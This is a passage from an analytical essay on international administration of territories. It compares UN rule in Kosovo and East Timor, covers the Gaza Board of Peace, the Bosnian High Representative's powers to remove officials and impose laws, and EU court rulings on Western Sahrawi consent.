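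Howard attributes much of the gap to divided leadership. In Kosovo, UN bodies, the European Union and the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe ran separate "pillars" of the administration, and the UN did not command KFOR. The mission had nine Special Representatives in 14 years, while East Timor had one throughout UNTAET's mandate, and its peacekeepers served under him. On this evidence, the UN can lead such a mission well, and interested neighbours do not guarantee success. NATO and the EU had strong reasons to want a stable Kosovo, while Australia, East Timor's neighbour, wanted a share of its oil and gas.

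Oil makes the comparison less reliable. East Timor's output grew about fivefold between 2000 and 2012, and Kosovo's about two and a half times, but East Timor's large Bayu-Undan gas field opened in 2004. Howard counts natural resources as a disadvantage because they often encourage corruption and weak government, but they also help explain the growth. Kosovo's disputed status helped divide the international leadership as well as the local population. With only two cases, nobody can fully separate the effect of the dispute from that of the management. East Timor's success was not secure either. Riots in 2006 killed at least 25 people and drove about 150,000 from their homes.

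Both missions held full powers, so these powers cannot explain why one did better. The Kosovo case shows that full powers are not enough to build a working state. Testing whether they are necessary would require a comparison with a mission that had to share authority from the start. Vieira de Mello admitted that his mission wasted several months before it properly involved the Timorese in making policy.

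### Gaza and the Board of Peace

On 17 November 2025 the Council entrusted the government of Gaza to a body outside the UN. Resolution 2803 endorsed President Donald Trump's plan for the territory, about a month after a ceasefire halted the war between Israel and Hamas. Thirteen members voted for it, and Russia and China abstained. *The Security Council as Architect?* (Southey, 2025) describes the resolution's two main institutions. The Board of Peace is a "transitional administration with international legal personality", which supervises a committee of Palestinian technocrats from Gaza. The International Stabilization Force may use "all necessary measures" to demilitarise the territory and provide security. The Council authorised both until the end of 2027.

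Trump chairs the Board. The plan attached to the resolution named only one other member, the former British prime minister Tony Blair. The resolution set no criteria for choosing the rest, guaranteed no Palestinian representation on the Board and created no UN body to oversee it. The Board only has to report to the Council every six months. The Secretary-General could replace the person in charge in Kosovo and East Timor, but the chair in Gaza is the president of the United States, a permanent member that can veto any attempt by the Council to restrain him.

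The resolution also made Palestinian self-determination conditional. The conditions for "a credible pathway" to statehood may be in place only after the Palestinian Authority has "faithfully carried out" a reform programme and Gaza's redevelopment has advanced. According to Chatham House's *What is Security Council Resolution 2803* (2025), the United States, the Board and to some extent Israel seem to decide whether the Authority has carried out the reforms.

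The resolution's supporters mainly cited the ceasefire, which had stopped most of the killing and which few governments wanted to risk by blocking the text. Eight mostly Arab and Muslim states, including Egypt, Qatar, Saudi Arabia and Turkey, backed the American draft, and the Palestinian Authority welcomed their statement. Panama's representative told the Council that "the perfect is the enemy of the good". A mandate also mattered legally, because without one a foreign force controlling Gaza could itself be an occupant, and occupation law would not allow it to transform the territory's government and economy. Many of the states the United States had asked for troops insisted on UN authority first.

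The critics argued that the Council had exceeded its powers. Under the prevailing view, it may not override peremptory norms such as self-determination. Sierra Leone's representative said that the Council could not "extinguish, suspend or condition" the right, but voted in favour. Southey adds that the Council may not delegate its powers to an outside body without keeping proper oversight, and that a separate regime for Gaza may deepen its division from the West Bank. Janelle Diller, in The Global's *Co-regulation or Outsourcing?* (2026), finds few safeguards to keep the Board within international law, and thinks the UN and the states acting through the Board may be legally responsible for harm attributable to them.

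Each side is right about a different part of the resolution. The danger of renewed war was a good reason to authorise a force and an interim administration quickly, but a much weaker one for leaving out rules on appointments, an independent auditor or a way for residents to complain, since none of these would have weakened the force. Supporters could reply that the United States might have withdrawn its plan if other states had insisted on such controls. This is possible, since the United States kept the consultations short and UN influence small, but that would explain why the safeguards are missing without justifying the decision to omit them.

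The experts' default rule would fill part of the gap. If the Board gains effective control of Gaza, occupation law should apply wherever the resolution is silent, because the Palestinian Authority never formally invited the Board and Israel, as the occupant, cannot consent on the Palestinians' behalf. Occupation law would then govern matters such as public land and the seizure of private property.

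A year after the vote, the Board had not reached that point. In *Trump's Board of Peace faults Israel and Hamas for failure to end Gaza war*, Cornwell (2026) writes that the Board's second report to the Council, in November 2026, accused both Israel and Hamas of failing to keep their commitments. Israel had not yet let the Palestinian committee enter Gaza or decided on the training and deployment of civilian police. This delayed the stabilisation force. Lee and Amiri (2026), in *Board of Peace delivers bleak report on Gaza*, quote the report's warning that if the ceasefire collapsed there would be "no administration to deploy".

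On 29 November Israel agreed to admit an "initial pilot" of the force, without giving a date. The next day its foreign minister said the troops would come from Morocco and Uganda, according to AsiaOne's *Board of Peace officials brief Trump and UN on Gaza developments* (2026). Nickolay Mladenov, who runs the Board day to day, called the decision a "critical and meaningful step forward". The American ambassador to the UN urged Israel to let the committee in as well. Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, rejected the charge of delay and blamed Hamas for refusing to disarm.

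The Board therefore had a mandate to govern Gaza but no control there. Southey warns that Israel could cite the Board's mandate to claim relief from its own duties. But those duties depend on the control Israel exercises, so the resolution did not transfer them to the Board, which was still outside Gaza.

### The colonial critique

Russia's representative called the arrangement "reminiscent of colonial practices". Critics had made the same charge against earlier UN missions, and it goes back to the League of Nations. After the First World War, the League's Covenant placed former German colonies and Ottoman lands under mandates because their peoples were supposedly "not yet able to stand by themselves". Victorious powers, such as South Africa in Namibia, governed these territories under the Covenant's "sacred trust" and sent annual reports to a commission in Geneva. The inhabitants had no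 vote on who their trustee would be or when they were ready to govern themselves.

The UN replaced the mandates with a trusteeship system in 1945, and the last trust territory, Palau, became independent in 1994. By then most states had rejected the idea behind the system. In 1960 the General Assembly declared that a people's lack of political, economic, social or educational preparation should never be a pretext for delaying independence. The reform conditions in Resolution 2803 are hard to reconcile with that declaration, as was the policy of "standards before status" in Kosovo, which required the territory to meet political and economic benchmarks before anyone would discuss its future.

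The British lawyer Ralph Wilde has developed this criticism furthest. *From Danzig to East Timor and Beyond* (Wilde, 2001) places the missions of 1999 in a history that began with the League, which supervised the Free City of Danzig and governed the Saar, a German coal region. International organisations took over territories to settle disputes about who should control them, or because they thought the local population could not govern well enough. In his 2008 book *International Territorial Administration*, Wilde argues that the second reason revived the "civilising mission" of the colonial powers. In both cases, an outsider governs people as wards, for their own good, and decides when they are ready to govern themselves, even though an international body may seem less selfish than an empire.

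Defenders reply that some territories had no functioning government to displace. Stahn (2005) describes the missions as filling vacuums in domestic law enforcement and courts. In East Timor, the militias had destroyed about 70 per cent of the physical infrastructure and most of the officials who ran the territory had fled, so somebody had to reopen the courts and restore the electricity. UNTAET also left after less than three years, when the Timorese had elected their own leaders, and no colonial power had planned to leave so quickly.

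The vacuum in Kosovo and East Timor was mainly a shortage of administrators. Kosovo Albanians had built their own parallel political institutions in the 1990s, and the Timorese had a united independence movement with a widely accepted leader, Xanana Gusmão. Lemay-Hébert argues that the UN nevertheless treated both territories as an "empty shell", co-opting local elites and marginalising the rest of the population. A shortage of trained judges is a good reason to bring in foreign ones for a while, but it does not show that the inhabitants cannot choose a government or decide what laws they want.

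The defence is weaker still in Gaza. Two years of war had destroyed much of the territory's administration, and few outside governments wanted Hamas to rebuild it. But in November 2026 a committee of Palestinians ready to take over public services was still waiting for Israel's permission to enter.

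## Removing elected officials and annulling laws

Foreign administrators in Kosovo and Bosnia overruled elected politicians. In Kosovo, a UN Special Representative annulled a resolution of an assembly that the UN had set up. Bosnia's administrator was the High Representative, a diplomat whom a group of foreign governments, rather than the UN, chooses to oversee the 1995 peace agreement. He could impose laws and dismiss anyone from a mayor to a president.

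### Reserved powers in Kosovo

In May 2001 the Special Representative, Hans Haekkerup, signed UNMIK's *Constitutional Framework for Provisional Self-Government in Kosovo*. It created an elected Assembly of 120 members, a president and a government. Chapter 5 gave them responsibility for most domestic matters, such as schools, health care and economic policy. Chapter 8 reserved other powers for the Special Representative, including monetary policy, the police, foreign relations and the final say on the budget and on judges. After consulting Kosovo's president, he could also dissolve the Assembly if the local institutions acted contrary to Resolution 1244. Even on Chapter 5 matters, a law took effect only when he promulgated it, so he could block one by not signing it. The framework provided for a special chamber of the Supreme Court to hear constitutional disputes, but UNMIK never set it up.

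The Assembly soon tested these limits. In February 2001 Yugoslavia and Macedonia had signed an agreement on their border, part of which ran along Kosovo, and Kosovo Albanian politicians wanted the Assembly to pass a resolution rejecting it. On 17 May 2002 Haekkerup's successor, Michael Steiner, pointed in UNMIK's *Press Statement* (2002) to article 9.1.26(a), which lets the Assembly pass resolutions only on Chapter 5 matters. Six days later the Assembly adopted the resolution by 85 votes to none, while its Serb members walked out, according to the broadcaster RFE/RL (2002).

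Steiner declared the resolution "null and void" the same day, in one sentence that cited his powers but gave no reasons (*Determination by SRSG*). He told the press that borders were a matter of foreign relations and therefore his alone to decide (UN News, *Security Council backs UN envoy veto of Kosovo Assembly's measure*, 2002). The UN Security Council (2002) agreed that the resolution was outside the Assembly's competence.

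Steiner read the framework correctly, and the Assembly had fair warning. But the framework defines resolutions as "non-binding declarations", so this one could not have moved the border. By annulling it, Steiner mainly told elected members that they could not express a view. He had reason to worry about Macedonia, where ethnic Albanian rebels had fought government forces the year before, but he could have reassured its government just as well by announcing that the resolution had no legal effect.

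### The origin of the Bonn powers

The Dayton Agreement ended the Bosnian war and left the country with two largely self-governing "entities", the Serb-dominated Republika Srpska and the Federation, shared by Bosniaks and Croats. Its Annex 10 required the High Representative to monitor and facilitate the civilian side of the peace, and made him the "final authority in theatre" on interpreting the annex.

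At first the High Representative in Bosnia could not impose anything. *Travails of the European Raj* (Knaus and Martin, 2003) describes how wartime leaders blocked the new institutions and stopped refugees from going home. In May 1997 the Peace Implementation Council, the group of governments and organisations behind the Dayton peace agreement, authorised him to stop broadcasts that incited violence. Peacekeepers seized Republika Srpska's television transmitters, and he demanded the resignation of the broadcaster's whole management board. This worked surprisingly well, and the council then expanded his powers.

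The council met in Bonn that December and "welcomed" the High Representative's intention to use his authority to interpret the peace agreement to make binding decisions. The Venice Commission's *Opinion on the Constitutional Situation in Bosnia and Herzegovina* (2005) reproduces the text. When the parties disagreed, he could impose interim measures that would last until Bosnian institutions adopted their own decision consistent with the agreement. He could also take "actions" against officials who missed meetings without good cause or who, in his judgment, had broken the agreement. A year later the council accepted that he could ban dismissed officials from running in elections or holding party posts "until further notice".

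The legal basis for these powers was weak at first, because it rested on the High Representative's interpretation of his own mandate and the approval of foreign governments. *Bosnia reclaiming local power from international authority*, a legal article, argues that verbs such as "monitor" and "facilitate" cannot be the real source of such powers. In a report to the Security Council, the government of Republika Srpska (2018) called the powers "legally fictitious". But in June 1998 the Council, acting under Chapter VII, had reaffirmed in Resolution 1174 that the High Representative could make binding decisions of the kinds listed at Bonn. After that, it was hard to argue that Bosnia could ignore those decisions. Neither the Council nor the Bonn meeting set a procedure for using the powers.

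### Laws imposed and officials removed

Knaus and Martin count 31 uses of the powers in 1998, 54 in 2001 and 153 in 2002. The totals include laws, dismissals and smaller orders. Some of the 2002 orders put into effect constitutional amendments that the main Bosnian parties had already negotiated, so the jump that year may overstate how used to ruling by decree the High Representative had become. The change in subject matter is more worrying. The early decisions dealt with threats to the peace, but by 2002 the High Representative was citing inefficient tax collection and the over-regulation of business.

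More than a hundred people had lost their posts by the end of 2002. One was Mile Marčeta, the elected Serb mayor of Drvar and a prominent advocate of refugees' right to return. Bosnian Croat extremists beat him severely in 1998. Although Marčeta had not obstructed the peace agreement, the High Representative, Wolfgang Petritsch, dismissed him the following year, with regret, because the attack and continuing threats kept him from his daily duties.

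The largest dismissal came on 30 June 2004, when Paddy Ashdown, a former leader of Britain's Liberal Democrats, removed about 60 Bosnian Serb officials, bringing the total dismissed to roughly 160 or more. Republika Srpska's authorities had not arrested any war crimes suspects in the nine years since the war. The most wanted was Radovan Karadžić, the wartime leader who had founded the Serb Democratic Party (SDS).

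The European Court of Human Rights' decision in *Kalinić and Bilbija v. Bosnia and Herzegovina* (2008) reproduces Ashdown's reasons for removing two officials. Dragan Kalinić was the speaker of Republika Srpska's parliament and president of the SDS. A special auditor had found unreported cash income and poorly documented withdrawals in the party's accounts, and Ashdown held Kalinić responsible for failing to make sure that none of the money reached Karadžić. The charge against Milorad Bilbija, a senior intelligence official whom Ashdown removed that December, was much vaguer. The order said he was part of a "culture of silence and deceit", "whether through his actions or his failures to act", but did not name anything he had done.

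Both orders took effect immediately and barred the men from public office, party posts and elections. Neither man had a right to a hearing first.

### The Venice Commission and the Constitutional Court

A week before the June dismissals, the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe, the continent's main human rights organisation, had asked the Venice Commission to examine the powers. The commission, the Council's panel of constitutional lawyers, reported in March 2005. It thought Bosnia could not have made the progress it had without the powers, and it did not find dismissal generally disproportionate to offences such as refusing to cooperate with the UN war crimes tribunal. But it called the arrangement "fundamentally incompatible with the democratic character of the state", because emergency powers should end with the emergency.

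The commission mainly objected that a political official made the dismissals without a fair hearing or any possibility of appeal. It recommended requiring an independent panel of lawyers to consent to each removal until the powers were phased out. The panel might consist of international experts, because some of the evidence was confidential. The commission also wanted the offences defined precisely, since the Bonn text was too vague for any panel to apply. In *Speech by the High Representative and European Union Special Representative, Paddy Ashdown*, Ashdown told Bosnia's parliament that he substantially agreed with the report. Neither he nor his successors created the panel.

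Bosnia's Constitutional Court already reviewed laws that the High Representative imposed, treating them as if parliament had passed them. It would not consider whether he had been justified in bypassing parliament, and it declined to review removals. In its *Odluka o dopustivosti i meritumu* (2006), the court upheld a complaint by Kalinić and Bilbija about their dismissals. It still did not review the dismissals themselves, but held that Bosnia had violated the men's right to an effective remedy and had to secure one. In practice, Bosnia would have to raise the matter with the international bodies responsible for the High Representative.

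The ruling appeared in Bosnia's official gazette on 20 March 2007. Three days later Christian Schwarz-Schilling, Ashdown's successor at the Office of the High Representative (OHR), issued the *Order on the Implementation of the Decision of the Constitutional Court* (2007). It directed Bosnia's presidency to send its concerns to him, as chair of the council's steering board, and required courts to reject any challenge to his decisions unless he consented. He would treat any attempt to create a domestic review mechanism as undermining the peace, which was a ground for removal from office.

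Schwarz-Schilling argued that the removals rested on his international mandate, which Bosnian courts could not override, and that people could already ask him to lift their bans. He or his predecessors had lifted bans in 50 cases, but they did so at their own discretion, not on appeal. The two men also failed at the European Court of Human Rights, which held that Bosnia was not responsible for the High Representative's acts.

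### Obstruction and dependency

Defenders of the powers argue that without them, the wartime parties would have stopped the peace settlement. The best evidence is the period before Bonn, when the High Representative could only persuade and made little progress. The Venice Commission considered his later decisions decisive for freedom of movement and helpful to returning refugees. Peacekeepers and foreign aid also contributed, so comparing the periods before and after Bonn cannot show how much the powers achieved alone.

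The evidence on the 2004 dismissals is less clear. Republika Srpska handed over its first suspect to the tribunal in January 2005, and others followed. But Serbia was also under pressure from the European Union to deliver suspects, and when police caught Karadžić in 2008, he was living in Belgrade. Many of the officials Ashdown removed may have been unable to hand him over.

Knaus and Martin, who ran a research institute working on south-eastern Europe, accept that some coercion was necessary at first but object that it taught local politicians to leave hard choices to the High Representative. Suppose a country needs a budget cut that will cost any party voting for it some seats. Parties that would otherwise have to weigh those seats against the country's bankruptcy can vote against the cut, keep their seats, and rely on the High Representative to impose it.

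Their strongest evidence comes from the November 2000 election, which brought the nationalists' opponents, the Alliance for Change, to power. The High Representative imposed ten laws the day after the vote, although the reason for bypassing parliament had been nationalist obstruction. Several parties in the Alliance then said they would form a government only if he took charge of the most controversial economic and social policies. One party stated in writing that he must also penalise anyone who obstructed change.

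Bosnian politicians also failed to agree before 1997, when nobody could yet impose a law for them, so dependency cannot explain those failures. Another possible explanation is the constitution, which gives each of the three main ethnic groups several ways to block legislation. The dependency argument is therefore stronger for the later years than for the whole period.

Constitutional reform partly tests the idea that politicians bargain when nobody will do it for them, because Ashdown told parliament that reform was the politicians' job and not his. In March 2006 the leaders of six main parties agreed on a package of amendments, according to the United Nations (2006), which supports the idea. But parliament narrowly rejected the package, and nationalist rhetoric grew worse. Leaving reform to the politicians gave the parties a reason to negotiate but did not remove their vetoes.

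### Dodik's conviction and the vacant office

In 2023 Republika Srpska's parliament passed two laws, one to stop publishing the High Representative's decisions in its official gazette and one to stop applying the Constitutional Court's rulings. Christian Schmidt, a German politician who had become High Representative in 2021, annulled both on 1 July. He also amended Bosnia's criminal code to make it an offence for officials to defy his decisions. Within days Milorad Dodik, Republika Srpska's president, signed the decrees bringing the annulled laws into force.

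On 26 February 2025, Bosnia's state court sentenced Dodik to a year in prison and banned him from the presidency for six years. An appeal panel upheld the judgment that August, and the election commission ended his term. He paid a fine instead of going to prison.

| | Kosovo's border resolution, 2002 | Bosnian removals, 2004 | Dodik, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Resolution 1244 and the Constitutional Framework | Annex 10, the Bonn text and Resolution 1174 | Criminal code, as Schmidt had amended it |
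| Who decided | Special Representative | High Representative | Bosnia's state court |
| Notice | Public warning six days earlier | None required | Indictment and trial |
| Reasons | Given to the press, not in the order | Written, but sometimes without a specific act | Written judgment |
| Appeal | None | None, only a request to lift the ban | Appeal panel |

Dodik had the hearing and the appeal that Kalinić and Bilbija lacked, and the court showed some independence by acquitting his co-defendant. But Schmidt himself had made it a crime to disobey him, and a fair trial on that charge could not settle whether one unelected official should have that power.

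Schmidt's resignation took effect on 1 July 2026, with no agreed successor. The United States had backed the Italian diplomat Antonio Zanardi Landi, but some European governments objected (Mavrak, *Propao dogovor u BiH, objavljeno tko privremeno mijenja Christiana Schmidta*, 2026). Katić reported in *Diplomatska ofanziva Evrope u BiH uoči izbora visokog predstavnika* that France, Germany and Britain wanted to keep the Bonn powers. The council's steering board made Schmidt's American deputy, Louis Crishock, acting High Representative and aimed to choose a permanent one by 14 July. The board said he would defend his predecessors' decisions under its political guidance (Federalna, *PIC imenovao Louisa J. Crishocka za vršioca dužnosti visokog predstavnika za BiH*, 2026). Crishock said that the office would stay and could still intervene (Jutarnji list, *Američki diplomat Crishock*, 2026).

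Oslobođenje's *Stiglo zvanično saopštenje PIC-a* (2026) reports that on 14 July the board again failed to agree and confirmed that Crishock would remain until it did. More than thirty years after the war, foreign governments were still arguing over who should hold these powers, and Bosnian voters had no say in the choice.

### When a dismissal could be acceptable

The Venice Commission would require a fair hearing, serious and sufficiently proven grounds, a proportionate penalty and a chance to appeal. Knaus and Martin add that the emergency must be concrete and verifiable, and that someone other than the administrator must check whether it still exists. Their model is the Roman dictator, who held emergency powers for at most six months and became an outlaw if he stayed on. They would also bar the High Representative from acting wherever a local court or procedure could handle the problem.

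An administrator should therefore have to name a specific act that broke a rule already in force. The 1997 broadcasts meet this condition, but the cases against Marčeta and Bilbija do not. Kalinić's case comes closer because the order identified a failure to supervise the party's money, but he had no chance to dispute the auditor's findings before losing his post.

A hearing may have to wait if an official is likely to start violence within days. The administrator could then suspend him for a month, give him the evidence and let an independent panel decide whether he returns. If the case relies on secret intelligence, a panel should still decide, with members who are allowed to see it. Any ban should have an end date, because judgments about people can be wrong or become outdated. A High Representative removed Dragan Čavić in 1998 for inciting violence against peacekeepers. In 2004, as president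 of Republika Srpska, Čavić publicly acknowledged the Srebrenica massacre.

Removing an elected official also overrides the people who voted for him, so they should choose his replacement soon afterwards. Republika Srpska held an early presidential election in November 2025, and Dodik's ally Siniša Karan won. An administrator may dislike that result, but it is not grounds for another dismissal.

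## Consulting people without their consent

Administrators who can overrule elected politicians often still consult local people. Consultation leaves the administrators free to ignore the views they hear, whereas a consent requirement would forbid them to act without agreement.

When the League of Nations governed the Saar, every decree began with the words "after consultation with the Elected Representatives of the people". In June 1923 the leaders of the Saar's parties protested that their advisory council had never heard of some important decrees before they were published, and that its advice counted only on minor matters. They wrote that the people regarded the phrase as an insult. Stahn reproduces their note in *Accountability And Legitimacy In Practice*.

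### What voters decided in East Timor

On 30 August 1999 the East Timorese voted against autonomy within Indonesia, which put them on a path to independence. Two months later, in Resolution 1272, the Security Council decided who would govern them until independence and with what powers. The East Timorese had not voted on either question. When the UN Security Council (1999) met to consider the draft resolution, Indonesia, Portugal and six other states attended as guests, but none of them represented the East Timorese.

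UNTAET, the UN mission, later treated the vote as the basis for its own institutions. Members of its councils and cabinets had to swear to respect the result, which was reasonable for bodies preparing for independence. They also had to swear to support UNTAET's work, which nobody had voted on.

Sérgio Vieira de Mello, the head of the mission, described his job as "benevolent despotism". *Post-Colonial Governments of Leading Strings* (Willner-Reid, 2006) compares such missions with a form of rule that John Stuart Mill defended in 1861, but only as a way of gradually training a people to govern themselves. Many Timorese would have rejected the idea that they needed training, but Mill's condition is a reason to look at how much power each new body gained.

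| Body | Who chose the members | What it could block | Who could overrule it |
|---|---|---|---|
| National Consultative Council, December 1999 | Vieira de Mello, after consulting political groups and the Church | Nothing | Vieira de Mello |
| Mixed cabinet, July 2000 | Vieira de Mello, after consultations | Nothing, though it could send the National Council's drafts back | Vieira de Mello |
| National Council, October 2000 | Vieira de Mello, partly from groups' nominations | Nothing | Vieira de Mello |
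| Constituent Assembly, August 2001 | Voters | The constitution | Nobody on the constitution, Vieira de Mello on other laws |
| Council of Ministers, September 2001 | Vieira de Mello, after consulting elected representatives | Nothing | Vieira de Mello |

### The appointed councils

Vieira de Mello set up an advisory body within weeks of arriving, through UNTAET's *Regulation No. 1999/2 on the Establishment of a National Consultative Council* (1999). Seven of its 15 members came from the CNRT, the coalition that had led the independence movement. Three came from other political groups, one from the Catholic Church and four from UNTAET. Vieira de Mello chaired the meetings and decided when the council could not reach a consensus, so he could sign a regulation into law even if all eleven Timorese members opposed it.

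Xanana Gusmão, the Timorese leader, later said that the members were there "to put our rubber stamp on Sergio's regulations". José Ramos-Horta, another independence leader, refused to join, saying that he had been powerless outside East Timor for long enough. *The “Empty-Shell” Approach* (Lemay-Hébert, 2011) quotes both men and Peter Galbraith, a senior UNTAET official, who recalled that the Timorese felt they had little choice but to ratify what the UN put in front of them. They believed that money would stop if they refused.

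Some UN staff agreed with the critics. Jarat Chopra, who ran UNTAET's district administration, resigned on 6 March 2000 because he saw no meaningful timetable for handing over power. He accused senior colleagues of "Stalinist" and "colonialist" practices. By his count, the mission had 174 professional staff in Dili, the capital, and 17 in the 13 districts that January. Chopra was in dispute with his superiors, so his account is not neutral, but 13 of the UN's district administrators then signed a protest against "autocratic decision-making".

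That spring Vieira de Mello asked trusted staff to redesign the mission. Their redesign produced a larger council and a cabinet of Timorese and foreign members in July 2000. UNTAET's *Regulation No. 2000/24 on the Establishment of a National Council* (2000) gave all 33 council seats to Timorese. Each of the thirteen districts had one seat, and others went to women's groups, students, farmers, trade unions, businesses and religious communities. Lusa's *Vieira de Mello Announces Members of National Council* reports that the council grew to 36 seats before it first met in October.

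The National Council could draft its own laws, elect its speaker and summon cabinet members for questioning. It normally had to hold a public hearing on a proposed law. But the administrator still appointed its members. Under the selection rules in UNTAET's *National Council Selection Process Finalized* (2000), the CNRT nominated seven members for his final approval, and he chose the members from other parties after consulting those parties. He approved a draft law only if he judged, "in his sole discretion", that it was consistent with his mandate.

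The cabinet had four Timorese and four foreign members. Vieira de Mello said in *SRSG's speech/ Radio UNTAET interview on new Cabinet* (2000) that Gusmão had discussed the names with civil society groups the day before and reported broad agreement. The Timorese took internal administration, infrastructure, economic affairs and social affairs, while foreigners kept the police, justice, finance and political affairs. Vieira de Mello broke tied votes under UNTAET's *Regulation No. 2000/23 on the Establishment of the Cabinet* (2000), and no cabinet decision took effect without his approval.

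He presented this as sharing executive authority, but in December 2000 the Timorese ministers threatened to resign. In their letter, they called themselves "caricatures of ministers in a government of a banana republic", with no power, duties or resources. João Carrascalão, the infrastructure minister, complained that they had no support staff and that foreigners took most of the decisions. Some of this was a complaint about resources, which more legal authority would not have solved.

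The appointed bodies did have some influence. In February 2001 the cabinet accepted the substance of the National Council's proposed calendar for independence, according to the United Nations' *Cabinet Endorses Truth and Reconciliation Commission* (2001). But the council would have had no remedy if Vieira de Mello had disagreed.

### An elected assembly under an unelected administrator

The East Timorese elected a Constituent Assembly on 30 August 2001, exactly two years after the independence vote. Of its 88 members, 13 represented districts and 75 came from a national list. UNTAET's *Regulation No. 2001/2 on the Election of a Constituent Assembly* (2001) required at least 60 of them to approve the constitution, so any 29 could block it. Vieira de Mello had no veto over the text, and his consent was needed only for any part of it to take effect before independence.

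The assembly had much less power over ordinary laws, because it could consider only the drafts that he referred to it. An all-Timorese Council of Ministers replaced the mixed cabinet and held its first formal meeting on 24 September, as the United Nations (2001) announced. The Chief Minister replaced Vieira de Mello as chair. But UNTAET's *Regulation No. 2001/28 on the Establishment of the Council of Ministers* (2001) kept the old rule that decisions had no effect without the administrator's approval, adding only that he must consult the ministers first. His final say ended with independence on 20 May 2002.

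The UN's main reply to its critics was that East Timor had no elected body to share power with in 1999. The CNRT had wide support, but people had voted on autonomy, not on a party. Making the CNRT the government would have given one movement control of the state before the first election. UN officials also argued that the territory had no administration left.

The second claim was exaggerated. A World Bank mission estimated that 20 to 25 per cent of civil servants had left, so most had stayed. The CNRT began holding village elections in late October 1999. Leaked UNTAET reports from two districts described the CNRT as trusted or indispensable in distributing food, yet recommended that the UN take over. One called for UNTAET to be "seen to be the administrative authority".

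The lack of an elected body was a good reason not to hand the CNRT full power in 1999, but it did not require a council that could block nothing. Vieira de Mello could, for example, have let a large majority of the Timorese members delay any regulation that was not urgent. The argument no longer applied once voters had elected the assembly, but he kept the final say for almost nine more months. By then his authority rested only on the Security Council's mandate. A journalist covering a National Council session before the election reported that nobody laughed when he joked to the members, "You won't be getting rid of me that easily".

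### The same design in Kosovo

Lemay-Hébert argues that the UN included local leaders in much the same way in Kosovo and East Timor, although the two places had little in common. East Timor had a united leadership and was set to become independent. Kosovo's Albanian leaders were rivals, its Serbs rejected them, and nobody had decided whether it would become independent.

The UN began with an advisory council in Kosovo too. In December 1999, three Albanian leaders agreed to give up their titles and dissolve their parallel governments by 31 January 2000. In return they joined a new Interim Administrative Council, whose Kosovar members often complained that the UN made the real decisions behind their backs. The bargain had a better justification than in East Timor, because competing governments could have started to fight each other, but the leaders still gave up their own institutions to join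 one they didn't control.

Lemay-Hébert thinks this approach cost both missions their legitimacy. In Kosovo, satisfaction with the UN mission fell from 63.8 per cent in the autumn of 2002 to 20.7 per cent in early 2004. Kosovo had an elected assembly throughout that period, but a foreign official kept the final say, and giving people a vote did not protect the mission's reputation. Unemployment and the delay over Kosovo's status also angered people, and the polls do not show how much each cause contributed. East Timor had no comparable polls.

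### The people and the population of Western Sahara

The argument in East Timor was about how much power the people's representatives should have, since everyone knew roughly who the people were. In Western Sahara, the parties also disagree about whom to consult. Morocco controls about 80 per cent of this former Spanish colony and claims all of it. The Polisario Front, a movement based in refugee camps in Algeria, seeks independence for the Sahrawi people.

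In 2016 the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) held that a trade agreement between the EU and Morocco did not cover Western Sahara, and that applying such an agreement there would require the consent of its people. The EU and Morocco then agreed to explicitly extend lower tariffs to products from the territory. EU officials consulted people there, and most of the social, economic and political groups that took part were in favour, but Polisario challenged the new agreement in court.

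On 4 October 2024 the court ruled for Polisario on this agreement and on a separate one about fishing. According to *Western Sahara* (2024), the CJEU's press summary of the judgments, the officials had consulted the territory's population, meaning whoever lives there, instead of its people. In the legal sense, a people is the political community that holds the right to self-determination, and this one includes the many Sahrawis who have lived in exile since the 1970s.

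The European Commission estimated that 25 per cent of the territory's inhabitants were of Sahrawi origin. If so, a poll of all the inhabitants could show 75 per cent approval even if every Sahrawi living there was opposed. Polisario's representative told the court that about half of the roughly 500,000 Sahrawis live in the Algerian camps and another quarter live elsewhere abroad. The court wrote that nobody had contradicted these numbers. The Commission, France and Spain later disputed this in a request that led to a further order from the CJEU, but the distinction between people and population does not depend on the exact count.

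Consulting the right people would not have been enough either, because the CJEU held that consultation differs from consent in both nature and purpose. The EU's governments could judge whether the Sahrawi people had consented and adapt the form that consent took, but they could not decide to do without it.

### Consent that a court may presume

A lower EU court had held in 2021 that the Sahrawis' consent had to be explicit. The CJEU disagreed, and set two conditions under which a court may presume it:

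- The agreement creates no legal obligations for the people.
- The people receive a "specific, tangible, substantial and verifiable benefit" from the use of the territory's natural resources, in proportion to how heavily others exploit them. The agreement must guarantee that the exploitation is sustainable and provide regular checks that the benefit reaches the people.

If both conditions hold, an objection from a movement that claims to represent the people does not by itself defeat the presumption. Legitimate representatives can defeat it by showing that the benefit or the checks are inadequate. The 2019 agreements met the first condition but clearly failed the second, because the tariff cuts benefited Morocco, not the Sahrawi people.

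Pelliconi and Odermatt (2024), in *Benefit v Consent*, welcome the court's definition of the people but object that the court substitutes economic benefit for consent. A people might prefer to leave its fish and minerals alone, or to refuse any deal that strengthens an occupation, but these reasons do not count under the court's test. The test also requires the people's representatives to prove that a benefit is inadequate, rather than requiring the parties who want the resources to prove that the people agreed.

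The court's approach has a practical advantage. Nobody has managed to hold a vote among all Sahrawis, partly because Morocco and Polisario disagree about who could take part. The Commission argued that requiring explicit consent through Polisario would make too much depend on one movement, and it questioned how representative that movement was. The court's conditions are also strict. *Furthering the Right to Self-Determination by EU Courts*, a commentary on the judgments, presents the court as a strong defender of self-determination.

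Pelliconi and Odermatt are right about the word "consent", however. The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties also presumes that a state accepts a right given to it by a treaty between other states, unless the state indicates otherwise. The CJEU kept the presumption but removed most of the effect of refusing. The court's conditions are a useful minimum standard for what a trustee owes the owners of a resource when it cannot ask them, but they cannot show that the owners agreed, especially when the owners' best-known representatives have openly refused.

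### The new agreement of October 2025

The court kept the old tariff arrangement in force for twelve months, citing legal certainty and the serious harm immediate annulment would do to the EU's external relations. The fishing agreement had already expired. EU governments authorised new negotiations on 10 September 2025 and approved the result on 2 October, two days before the deadline. The new agreement has applied provisionally since 3 October, according to a question to the Commission by Agirregoitia Martínez (2025), *Provisional EU-Morocco agreement and consultation of Western Sahara*. It also needs the European Parliament's consent, according to Agence Europe's *EU Council gives green light to revised EU-Morocco Association Agreement*.

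*Council Decision (EU) 2025/2022* (2025) sets out how the agreement is meant to pass the court's test. The EU will fund water, energy and desalination projects in the region and send more humanitarian aid to the Sahrawi camps in Algeria. Labels on fruit and vegetables will name the region of origin. The EU and Morocco will jointly assess the benefits.

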